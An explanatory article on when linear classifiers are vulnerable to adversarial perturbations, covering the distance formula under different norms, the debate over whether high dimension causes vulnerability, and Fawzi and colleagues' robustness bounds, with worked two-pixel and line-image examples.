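# When linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and when they are not

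## Linear classifiers and the smallest change that flips them

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each number in the input by a fixed weight, adding up the products and a constant, and picking the class by the sign of the total. Linear classifiers are common in document classification, where they come close to the accuracy of more complicated models and train faster. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to flip the classifier's decision. For example, a slight change to the pixels in a photograph of a panda can make a program label it a gibbon. Adversarial perturbations became famous through neural networks, which are not linear. Linear classifiers are still worth studying first, because there is an exact formula for the smallest change that flips their decision, and because researchers have disagreed since 2014 about whether linearity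 itself causes the vulnerability.

### A classifier for two pixels

A linear classifier for two-pixel images might compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels' brightnesses, and assign class +1 to positive scores and class −1 to negative ones. In general, the score is w·x + b, where w is the weight vector and b is a constant called the bias. Here w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The image x = (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and goes to class +1, while a black image, (0, 0), scores −5 and goes to class −1.

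The images with a score of zero form the decision boundary, here the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The weight vector, (3, 4), is perpendicular to this line. A step in the direction (4, −3) changes the score by 12 − 12 = 0, so it runs parallel to the boundary, while a step in the direction (3, 4) raises the score more than any other step of the same length. In MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels, so the boundary is a flat surface of 783 dimensions. The weight vector is still perpendicular to it, and a step in that direction still raises the score the most.

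Training sets w and b from labelled examples, using one of several methods. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the inputs of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is closer, so its boundary bisects the segment between the two averages at a right angle. A support vector machine (SVM) puts the boundary as far as it can from the nearest training inputs, but allows some inputs to fall on the wrong side when no flat boundary separates the classes. Logistic regression converts the score t into a probability of class +1, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and chooses w and b to make the training labels as likely as possible.

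The predicted probability is a poor guide to an image's distance from the boundary. A score of 20 corresponds to near certainty, but dividing w and b by ten reduces the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88 without moving the boundary.

### The puzzle of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained several classifiers on MNIST and searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong label. They always found one, and it was usually hard to see. They measured each change by its root-mean-square size per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64 percent misclassified every training image after changes averaging 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen changes, caused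 errors on 5 percent of images.

The paper's linear classifiers behaved in much the same way. One with 7.4 percent test error misclassified every training image after changes averaging 0.062. Noise of 0.1 left its error at 5.0 percent, no worse than on clean images, and noise of 0.3 raised it to 15.6 percent. A much heavier penalty on large weights raised the required change to 0.14, but it also raised the test error to 20 percent.

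Adversarial examples are near-copies of correctly classified images that a classifier gets wrong, and linear classifiers have them even though their boundaries are flat. To explain how a classifier can fail on such images and still do well on images it has never seen, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failures sit in pockets of image space. The pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never hits one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby, as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. This cannot explain the failures of their own linear classifiers, because everything on one side of a flat boundary gets the same label, which leaves no room for pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient by itself to produce adversarial examples.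 For the same reason, Tanay and Griffin (2016) later looked for an account that works with a flat boundary in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

Classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations after more than a decade of work on defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the problem affects most convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. The smallest change that flips a linear classifier's prediction is fully worked out, but Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) return to the linear case in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* because they consider the mathematics of attacks on even simple linear classifiers incomplete.

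### The distance formula

Suppose an input x has a positive score s = w·x + b. Adding a perturbation r changes the score to s + w·r, so the decision flips when w·r ≤ −s. Landing exactly on the boundary counts as a flip by convention, though *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies its perturbations by 1.02 to make sure they cross it. The next step is to find how far a perturbation of a given size can push the score.

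The answer depends on how one measures size. For any measure ‖r‖, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value that |w·r| can take when ‖r‖ is at most 1. A perturbation of size ε can therefore move the score by as much as ε‖w‖∗ and no further. A flip is possible exactly when ε‖w‖∗ is at least |s|, and the smallest flipping perturbation has size

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

If size means Euclidean length (L2), then w·r is the length of w times the length of r times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest in magnitude when r is parallel to w, so the best attack moves straight toward the boundary, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. If size means the largest change to any one pixel (L-infinity), the best attack shifts every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. These shifts change the score by a total of ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute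 weights, the L1 norm. If size means the total change over all pixels (L1), the best attack changes only the pixel whose weight has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm is that absolute value.

For the two-pixel classifier at x = (3, 4), where the score is 20, the numbers are these:

| Measure of the change | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Smallest flipping size | Perturbation | New image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
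| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) | (0.14, 1.14) |
| L1 | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

All three new images lie on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The L1 attack gives one pixel a brightness of −1, which a camera cannot record. The formula does not account for limits on brightness, so for real images it gives a lower bound on the change an adversary needs.

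All of this predates the study of adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. With ten classes, as in MNIST, a linear classifier computes ten scores and picks the highest. The boundary between any two digits is again flat, and its weight vector is the difference between the two digits' weight vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the smallest of the nine distances from the input to the boundaries between the winning digit and its rivals.

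For a single linear classifier, the choice between L2 and L-infinity matters little. The ratio of an input's L2 distance from the boundary to its L-infinity distance is the same for every input. It equals the L1 norm of the weight vector divided by its L2 norm, which is 7/5 for the weights (3, 4). Changing the norm therefore only rescales the distances, as Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. The choice does matter when comparing two classifiers. The weight vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have Euclidean length 5, so an input that scores 20 under each is 4 away from either boundary in L2. In L-infinity it is 2.86 away from the first boundary and 4 away from the second, because changing a pixel of weight zero does not affect the score. With 784 pixels, the ratio can be anything from 1, when a single pixel carries all the weight, to 28, when the weights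 are all equal in size.

No single measure of a "small" change to a picture is best in all cases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy prefer L-infinity because a digital image stores each pixel with limited precision, so a classifier should ignore any change below that precision. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard reply in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) with a toy set of pale grey drawings in which a basketball, a football and an umbrella differ by no more than 0.11 at any pixel. A seemingly modest L-infinity limit of 0.11 would therefore let an adversary turn one object into another.

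### Why random noise does so little

The same geometry explains half of the 2013 puzzle. Only the part of a perturbation that lies along w changes the score. A chosen perturbation lies entirely along w, whereas a random one in d dimensions typically has a component along w of only about 1/√d of its length. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for every linear classifier, random noise must be longer than the smallest chosen perturbation by a factor proportional to √d to flip more than a small fixed share of decisions.

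If random noise is allowed to flip 1 percent of decisions, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a factor of √d/2.33, which is 12 for a 784-pixel digit and 24 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. Fawzi and colleagues found similar factors when they trained linear SVMs to tell fours from fives and aeroplanes from cars, after scaling every image to length 1. For the digits, the smallest perturbation that flipped the decision had an average length of 0.08, while random noise had to reach 0.97, about twelve times as much and nearly as long as the image. For the photographs, the lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, a factor of about 24.

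But the factor is the same for robust and fragile linear classifiers, so it cannot explain why the chosen perturbations are small. Fawzi and colleagues judge their size against the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits. A change one ninth as long was enough to flip the SVM's decision. That ratio depends on where the boundary lies relative to the data, and nothing in the distance formula forces it to be so low.

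### Error, robustness and margin

Comparing whole classifiers requires combining the distances of many inputs, and which classifier comes out best can depend on which of the common methods is used to combine them.

Clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error at size ε is the share it gets wrong when an adversary can change each input by up to ε. For a linear classifier, if y is the true class (+1 or −1), then y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗ is the signed distance from the input to the boundary, positive if the input is on the correct side. Robust error is the share of inputs for which this distance is at most ε, and at ε = 0 it equals the clean error. Because any single ε is somewhat arbitrary, Göpfert and colleagues recommend plotting robust error over the whole range of sizes.

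Fawzi and colleagues analyse average robustness, the mean over the data of the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the classifier's decision. In the L2 case, that size is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ for an input x. Average robustness doesn't depend on the true labels, so an input far on the wrong side of the boundary adds as much to it as one equally far on the right side.

The margin of a support vector machine is the smallest distance from the boundary to any training input, whereas average robustness is the mean distance. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, restate an older result from robust optimisation. When a flat boundary can separate the training data, the classifier with the largest margin also withstands the largest ε without any training errors.

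Four two-pixel images are enough to show that these measures differ. The images (3, 4) and (1, 1) belong to class +1, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) belong to class −1. All distances are in L2.

| Classifier | Clean error | Smallest signed distance | Average robustness | Robust error at ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (3, 4), b = −5 | 0% | 0.40 | 1.45 | 50% |
| SVM: w = (0, 1), b = −0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0% |
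| Nearest-centroid: w = (1.5, 2.5), b = −5 | 25% | −0.34 | 1.63 | 25% |
| Constant: w = (0, 0), b = 1 | 50% | undefined | infinite | 50% |

The SVM has the widest margin and no robust error at this ε, but its average robustness is the lowest in the table. The average includes the outlying image (3, 4), which is 4 away from the first boundary but only 3.5 from the SVM's. The nearest-centroid classifier has higher average robustness than both but misclassifies (1, 1).

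The constant classifier in the last row labels every image +1. No perturbation can flip its label, so its average robustness is infinite, but it mislabels half the images. A classifier with nonzero weights can also be robust but inaccurate. With w = (3, 4) and b = 1,000, the boundary is about 200 units from all four images, and they all get the same label. Fawzi and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorems by capping the size of b relative to w.

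Training can also produce a constant classifier unintentionally. Adversarial training, a standard defence, fits the classifier to the worst perturbation of each training input, up to a chosen size ε. Faghri and colleagues note that if ε is large enough, the best solution always predicts the label that is more frequent in the training data.

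## Does high dimension make every linear classifier vulnerable?

The smallest L-infinity change that flips a linear classifier's decision is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has one term per pixel, so it tends to grow as images get larger. The best-known argument that linearity causes adversarial vulnerability relies on this growth.

### Many tiny changes that add up

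The argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from the premise that a classifier should ignore changes too small for a digital image to store. An 8-bit image has 256 levels of brightness, so it can't store changes smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white.

The worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The paper writes this shift as εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the dimension, here the number of pixels.

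The limit ε does not depend on n, but the shift εmn grows in proportion to n if m stays the same. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255. In a 784-pixel digit, the shift is 0.03, which would rarely matter. In a grey photograph with 12 million pixels, it is about 470. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compare this to steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. The classifier responds to whatever pattern matches its weights, even if other patterns in the picture are far stronger.

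The paper says in its introduction that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", but its derivation concludes only that a linear model "can have" them if its input has enough dimensions. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim, because whether the prediction flips depends on how the shift in score compares with the original score, which the argument does not include.

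### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tested the idea on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of the original images. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss, and the error rose to 99 percent. With shifts of the same size, a linear classifier for all ten digits had an error of 99.9 percent and an average confidence of 79.3 percent.

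The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the training loss. This is exactly the worst L-infinity perturbation of that size for a two-class linear classifier, but only an approximation of it for most models.

A shift of 0.25 is about 64 times the storage precision that the argument starts from. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead defend it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the digits afterwards. Tanay and Griffin dispute whether changes this visible should count as adversarial. Even if they do count, the experiment can't show whether the dimension was responsible, because every image had 784 pixels. It is still good evidence that ordinary training can produce a fragile linear classifier.

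### Three versions of the claim

"Linearity is sufficient" might mean that every linear classifier is vulnerable once the dimension is high enough, or only that every *accurate* linear classifier is vulnerable on realistic data. It might also mean that ordinary training produces a vulnerable classifier, whether or not a more robust one exists.

High dimension does not make every linear classifier vulnerable. If a classifier gives weight to only one pixel, the sum of its absolute weights is the absolute value of that one weight, however many pixels the image has. The mean absolute weight m falls as 1/n, so εmn doesn't grow. Such a classifier may be useless, but there are accurate counterexamples too. Tanay and Griffin describe a problem with 10,000-pixel images in which one half of the image is either all black or all white. A linear SVM makes no errors on this problem and has, by their definition,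 no adversarial examples.

High dimension isn't necessary for vulnerability either. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) sets up a two-dimensional image space where infinitely many straight lines separate the two classes. It argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension.

The other two versions are harder to settle. The claim about accurate classifiers depends on how large the score is before any attack, and the claim about training depends on which weights the training method produces.

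### The score can grow too

Tanay and Griffin object that the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as images get larger. The ratio of the shift to the score then stays constant, and so does the perturbation per pixel that an adversary needs.

This is exactly right when the extra pixels are copies. Suppose we replace each pixel with a 10 × 10 block of identical pixels, give every copy the original weight, and multiply the bias by 100. The scores and the sum of the absolute weights both become 100 times as large, so the smallest L-infinity perturbation stays the same. The Euclidean length of the weight vector becomes only 10 times as large, so the smallest L2 perturbation becomes 10 times as long, as does the image itself.

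Tanay and Griffin checked this on the same 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by linear interpolation, which multiplied the dimension by 51, and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7 percent at either size. To make it misclassify 99 percent of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones.

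That is a 6.7-fold increase, while the image width grew 7.1-fold. The root-mean-square change per pixel fell only slightly, from 0.164 to 0.155. If the scores had stayed the same while the shift grew in proportion to n, the change needed per pixel would have fallen about fiftyfold.

The larger L2 figure does not mean that the large images are safer. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that changing every pixel by a fixed amount produces an L2 change proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. An L2 limit therefore has to grow with the width of the image to represent the same visible change.

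Tanay and Griffin's condition is too weak to cover every case, though. The score is a sum of n products, each a weight times a pixel value. Suppose the pixel values are centred on zero. If the products are positive about as often as they are negative, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically grows like √n. The adversary's changes to the score don't cancel, because the adversary chooses the sign of each one. The score grows as fast as the adversary's shift only if the average product stays well away from zero, which means that each new pixel must add roughly as much evidence about the class as the old ones did, as copied and interpolated pixels do.

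The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls high dimension "a potential cause" of adversarial examples for linear classifiers. It notes that small perturbations succeed when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

The answer can depend on how an experiment scales its images. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) reports that the gap between a linear classifier's training and test errors under L-infinity attack widened as the dimension rose. But the experiment gave images the same Euclidean length in all three datasets, which differed in dimension. With that scaling, the root-mean-square pixel value shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the dimension, so a fixed change per pixel becomes larger relative to the image. Tanay and Griffin kept the brightness range fixed instead, which is closer to photographing the same scene at a higher resolution.

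### Strong signals and thin ones

A calculation with artificial data, not taken from any of these papers, shows when each side is right. The data come from two equally common classes with means μ and −μ, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The nearest-centroid classifier has weight vector μ and no bias, and no other classifier is more accurate on these data.

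At the average of class +1, the score is μ·μ, or ‖μ‖₂². Dividing by the dual norm gives the smallest L-infinity change that flips the decision there:

‖μ‖₂² / ‖μ‖₁.

The clean accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖₂), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. An L-infinity attack of size ε lowers the accuracy to Φ(‖μ‖₂ − ε‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖₂).

If every coordinate of μ equals c, the flipping size is nc²/(nc) = c, whatever the dimension. If every coordinate equals 2/√n, then ‖μ‖₂ is always 2 and the clean accuracy is always 97.7 percent, but the flipping size is 2/√n. With c = 0.2, the two problems are identical at n = 100 and then part ways:

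| Signal in each coordinate | n | Clean accuracy | L-infinity flipping size at the class average | Robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 97.7% | 0.2 | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.2 | almost 0% |
| 2/√n = 0.02 | 10,000 | 97.7% | 0.02 | almost 100% |
| 2 in one coordinate, 0 elsewhere | 10,000 | 97.7% | 2 | 2.9% |

In the second row, increasing the dimension a hundredfold makes the classifier both more accurate and more robust at ε = 0.1. In the third row, the same increase destroys its robustness. The last row has the same total signal as the third, but concentrated in one coordinate, and the attack has little effect.

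The flipping size is an average of the signals |μᵢ|, with each coordinate weighted in proportion to its signal. Higher dimension therefore lowers the flipping size when the coordinates the classifier relies on each carry less signal as their number grows. This can happen even if the total signal increases. With a signal of n^(−1/4) per coordinate, raising n from 100 to 10,000 increases ‖μ‖₂ from 3.2 to 10 and moves the clean accuracy closer to 100 percent, but the flipping size falls from 0.32 to 0.1.

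When the signal is spread evenly and thinly across the coordinates, choosing other weights does not help. A straight path from one class average to the other changes each coordinate by only 4/√n. Any classifier that labels both averages correctly must switch labels somewhere along that path, so at least one average is within 2/√n of the boundary in every coordinate. On such data, the claim about accurate linear classifiers is essentially true, but the same argument also applies to classifiers with curved boundaries because it does not depend on linearity.

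Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse a similar problem with one strong feature added. The strong feature equals the true class, +1 or −1, in 95 percent of cases. The other d features are weak, each with unit noise and an average of η times the class. A linear classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99 percent accurate when η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 features. An adversary who can move each feature by 2η (0.06 in this example) can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average, which reduces the accuracy to below 1 percent.

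A linear classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust on this problem. It is right 95 percent of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its prediction. Any accuracy above 95 percent has to come from the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier, linear or not, with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under this attack.

Real images contain both kinds of signal. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training of linear classifiers on MNIST gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Giving the classifier more of these pixels improved its clean accuracy but made it less robust. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are closer to the second row of the table, because interpolation spreads each old pixel over many new ones without weakening it. Adding weak features therefore supports the argument that high dimension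 causes vulnerability, while raising the resolution counts against it, even though both increase n.

### What training does with extra pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct one point in the original arithmetic for ordinary training. Gradient descent usually starts from random weights with a variance of 1/n, which keeps the output at a similar size however many inputs there are. The mean absolute weight m then shrinks as 1/√n, so the shift εmn grows as √n instead of n. Going from 784 pixels to 40,000 multiplies the shift by about 7, not 51. For the shift to stop growing, the weights would have to shrink as 1/n.

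This analysis describes a classifier before training. Enlarged images are a good test of what happens afterwards, because any robust classifier for the small images can be turned into one for the enlarged images by averaging each block of copied pixels first. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a version of this for classifiers of every kind. If each MNIST pixel becomes a b × b block, the L2 perturbation that is enough to fool all possible classifiers becomes exactly b times as long, so resolution alone makes the problem neither harder nor easier. In the paper's experiments, however, classifiers trained in the ordinary way became less robust on larger images, while the robustness of those trained on adversarial examples scaled as the theorem predicts. The paper attributes the difference to the training process.

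*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports the same experiment with a single linear layer. At the original size, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.4 percent, and 53.9 percent under an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1. The researchers then copied pixels to make the images two, three and four times as wide, and trained with and without weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Converted from the paper's ratios, the accuracies under attack were roughly these:

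| Image width in pixels | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 54% | not reported |
| 56 | 18% | 53% |
| 84 | 5% | 52% |
| 112 | 5% | 54% |

Weight decay reduced clean accuracy only slightly. At the largest image size, the classifier kept 98.7 percent of its original accuracy with the penalty and 99.2 percent without it. Larger images did need a stronger penalty. The paper concludes that input dimension and vulnerability have no inherent relationship.

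Part of the reason is probably that gradient descent gives every copy of a pixel the same update, since each step changes the weights by a combination of training images. Without weight decay, any random differences between the copies' starting weights therefore remain throughout training. These differences cancel within each block on clean images, but an adversary can change each copy separately so that their effects add up. Weight decay gradually removes the differences by shrinking every weight at each step.

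This may also explain why Tanay and Griffin's classifier remained robust on images seven times as wide. An SVM's objective penalises large weights, and Tanay and Griffin note that they used more regularisation than would have given the lowest error.

So the claim about training holds for some training methods and fails for others, even on the same images and at nearly the same accuracy. The question is still open for neural networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested a range of networks on the same images at several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. They could not tell whether the cause was the geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

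### The gap between random and chosen perturbations

Fawzi and colleagues prove that for every linear classifier, whatever the data and training, the gap in length between random noise and the smallest adversarial perturbation grows as √n, where n is the dimension.

Suppose an input lies at L2 distance Δ from the boundary, and we add noise of length R in a uniformly random direction. We choose the axes so that the first points straight at the boundary, and let u₁ be the first coordinate of the noise's unit direction vector. The noise moves the input a distance R·u₁ toward the boundary, so it flips the decision only if R·u₁ ≥ Δ, or u₁ ≥ Δ/R.

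The squares of the direction's n coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so u₁ is typically about 1/√n in size. The proof makes this precise with two bounds on the probability that u₁ reaches some value t:

(1 − t²)ⁿ/12 ≤ P(u₁ ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−nt²/2).

Now let δ be the share of random directions that may flip the decision, with δ below 1/12. Setting t = Δ/R in the upper bound shows that noise of length

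R = Δ√n / √(2 ln(2/δ))

flips at most a share δ. The lower bound shows that at least a share δ flips once R reaches Δ/√(1 − (12δ)^(1/n)), which is never more than Δ√n/√(1 − 12δ). The tolerable length of random noise therefore lies between two multiples of Δ√n. Because this is true at every input, it is also true of the averages over the data.

For δ = 1 percent and n = 784, the two bounds on the factor are 8.6 and 19. The factor for the SVM on fours and fives is about 12, which lies between them.

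The distance Δ cancels out of the ratio, so the gap by itself doesn't show that a classifier is vulnerable. In the Gaussian example with n = 10,000, the class averages are 20 away from the boundary when each coordinate carries a signal of 0.2, and 2 away when each carries 0.02. To flip 1 percent of decisions at the class average, random noise needs a length of about 860 in the first case and about 86 in the second, which is 43 times the distance to the boundary in both. But shifting every coordinate by 0.1 causes almost no errors in the first case and makes the classifier wrong on nearly every input in the second.

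The factor of √n also depends on measuring perturbations in the L2 norm. If each coordinate can instead change by up to ε, the worst-case perturbation shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, while moving each coordinate up or down by ε at random typically shifts it by ε‖w‖₂. The ratio between these shifts reaches √n only if all the weights are equal in size. If the classifier relies on a single pixel, random noise shifts the score as far as the worst-case perturbation does, and in the harmful direction half the time.

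The gap does explain how a fragile classifier can be accurate. The variation within each class acts like random noise, which a classifier can withstand even when a small adversarial perturbation would cross the boundary. Suppose each coordinate carries a signal of only 0.02. With 100 coordinates, the nearest-centroid classifier's accuracy is 58 percent, too low to be useful. With 10,000, it is 97.7 percent. The L-infinity change that flips a class average is 0.02 in both cases, so the extra coordinates make the classifier accurate enough to use without changing how fragile it is.

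## How the distance between class averages limits robustness

A small perturbation can flip a linear classifier's decision only where the score is small relative to the weights. The distance between the average inputs of the two classes limits how large an accurate linear classifier's scores can be. Fawzi and colleagues call this distance the distinguishability of the classes. They used it to prove an upper limit on the average robustness of linear classifiers, whatever the training method.

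### The bound and its proof

Suppose the two classes are equally common, no input is longer than M in L2, and the classifier has no bias (b = 0). Write m₊ and m₋ for the average inputs of classes +1 and −1, and R for the clean error. Then

average robustness ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR.

In the linear case, the proof starts by rescaling w to length 1, which does not move the boundary. An input x with true class y then lies at distance |w·x| from the boundary. If the classifier labels x correctly, this distance equals y(w·x). If it labels x wrongly, y(w·x) is negative and the distance equals y(w·x) + 2|w·x|. Average robustness is therefore the average over all inputs of y(w·x), with 2|w·x| added for each misclassified input.

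Half the inputs belong to class +1 and have an average score of w·m₊, while the other half belong to class −1 and have an average score of w·m₋. The average of y(w·x) is therefore ½w·(m₊ − m₋), which is at most ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ because w has length 1. The correction applies to a share R of the inputs and is at most 2M, so it adds at most 2MR.

This proof uses linearity only once, to show that the average score of a class equals the score of its average input, even if that average looks like no member of the class. A linear classifier therefore cannot give one class high scores and the other low scores without also giving very different scores to the two averages. If the averages are close together, this requires large weights, which increase the effect of an adversarial perturbation by as much as they increase the difference between the two averages' scores.

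When the classes have unequal shares p₊ and p₋, or the classifier has a bias, the bound becomes

average robustness ≤ ‖p₊m₊ − p₋m₋‖₂ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4R).

This version needs the cap on the bias mentioned earlier, |b| ≤ M‖w‖₂. The bias adds b(p₊ − p₋) to the average of y(w·x + b). It also means an input can lie up to 2M from the boundary, which doubles the error term.

The class averages of the four two-pixel images used earlier to compare classifiers are (2, 2.5) and (0.5, 0). They are 2.92 apart, so an error-free linear classifier can have an average robustness of at most 1.46. The classifier with weights (3, 4) reaches 1.45 and the SVM 1.25. The nearest-centroid classifier reaches 1.63, which is possible only because it misclassifies one image. With R = 25 percent and M = 5, the general bound for that classifier is 6.46, about four times its actual average robustness. The bound is this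 loose because its error term allows for the misclassified image to be as far as 10 from the boundary, when it is only 0.34 away.

### What the general lemma assumes

Fawzi and colleagues derive the linear bound from a lemma that is not limited to linear classifiers. The lemma assumes that inputs with scores close to zero are close to the boundary. Specifically, there must be constants τ > 0 and 0 < γ ≤ 1 such that every input x is within τ|f(x)|^γ of an input on or across the boundary, where f(x) is the score of x. Linear classifiers satisfy this with γ = 1 and τ = 1/‖w‖₂, by the distance formula. A constant classifier cannot satisfy it because it has no boundary.

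Under this assumption, if F is the largest absolute score on the data,

average robustness ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₊ × average score of class +1 − p₋ × average score of class −1 + 2FR)^γ.

The proof follows the same steps as the proof for linear classifiers. The factor 4^(1−γ) comes from combining four groups of inputs, one for each combination of class and decision.

The assumption is mild, since older results in algebraic geometry establish it for analytic functions on a bounded region and, with γ = 1, for piecewise linear functions. But getting a usable number from the lemma requires values for τ and γ and a limit on the difference between the average scores. Fawzi and colleagues found these for linear and quadratic classifiers and left deep networks as an open problem.

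### Vertical and horizontal lines

The main example is a set of square images with d pixels. Each image in class +1 contains one vertical line, and each image in class −1 contains one horizontal line. The line has brightness 1 and the background 0, plus a small amount a at every pixel in class +1 and minus a at every pixel in class −1. With 25 pixels, each class has five images.

A linear classifier cannot sort these images by the direction of the line, as a person would, because averaging the vertical lines over all their positions gives a uniform grey, and so does averaging the horizontal ones. The two averages differ only by the brightness offset, 2a at each pixel, so their L2 distance is 2a√d. The bound therefore limits the average robustness of any error-free linear classifier to at most a√d. If a is zero, the averages coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes.

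One linear classifier reaches the limit. It adds up all the pixels and assigns class +1 if the total exceeds √d, the total brightness of a line without the offset. It classifies every image correctly, but every image lies exactly a√d from its boundary, so its robustness approaches zero as a does. With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, the distance is 0.1, and the attack changes each pixel by 0.02, or about 5 of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image.

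Fawzi and colleagues also checked the bound beyond the error-free case by listing every way a linear classifier can divide the ten images. They found that it is exact for error-free classifiers and reasonably close at other error rates. The bound rises steeply, from 0.1 with no errors to about 1.0 with one error in ten images.

In this example, high dimension alone does not make the classifier vulnerable. If a stays fixed, L2 robustness grows with the width of the image, and the L-infinity change needed to alter the classification is a at any size. Fawzi and colleagues instead shrink a as 0.1/√d, which keeps L2 robustness at 0.1 for every image size.

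A quadratic classifier can do much better. For images with four pixels, where x₁ and x₂ form the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right, Fawzi and colleagues use the score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄.

The score factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). Each factor is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so adding the same offset to every pixel doesn't change the score. For a vertical line, the two differences are both +1 or both −1, so the score is 1. For a horizontal line, one is +1 and the other is −1, so the score is −1.

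To flip the decision, an adversary has to bring one difference to zero. The smallest change that does this moves two pixels toward each other by ½ each and has length 1/√2, or about 0.71, for any a. The best error-free linear classifier has a robustness of 2a on the same images, which is 0.1 if a = 0.05.

The quadratic classifier is also nearly as robust as any error-free classifier can be. With a = 0.05, each image is 1.43 away from the nearest image of the other class. The straight path between them must cross the boundary of any error-free classifier, so the two images' distances from the boundary add up to at most 1.43. Pairing up the four images this way shows that no error-free classifier can have an average robustness above 0.714.

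### The bound for quadratic classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues prove a second bound for classifiers with the score xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. It replaces the class averages with matrices C₊ and C₋, which hold the average product of every pair of pixels in each class:

average robustness ≤ 2√(K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖∗ + 2M²KR).

Here ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K limits how unequal in size the largest and smallest eigenvalues of A can be. The published formula has M where the proof needs M², which makes no difference when all images have length 1.

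Two classes can have the same average image and still differ in which pixels tend to be bright together, as vertical and horizontal lines do, so the quadratic limit does not shrink to zero with a. But this limit is loose. For the four-pixel images with a = 0.05, it is 2.19, three times what any error-free classifier can achieve.

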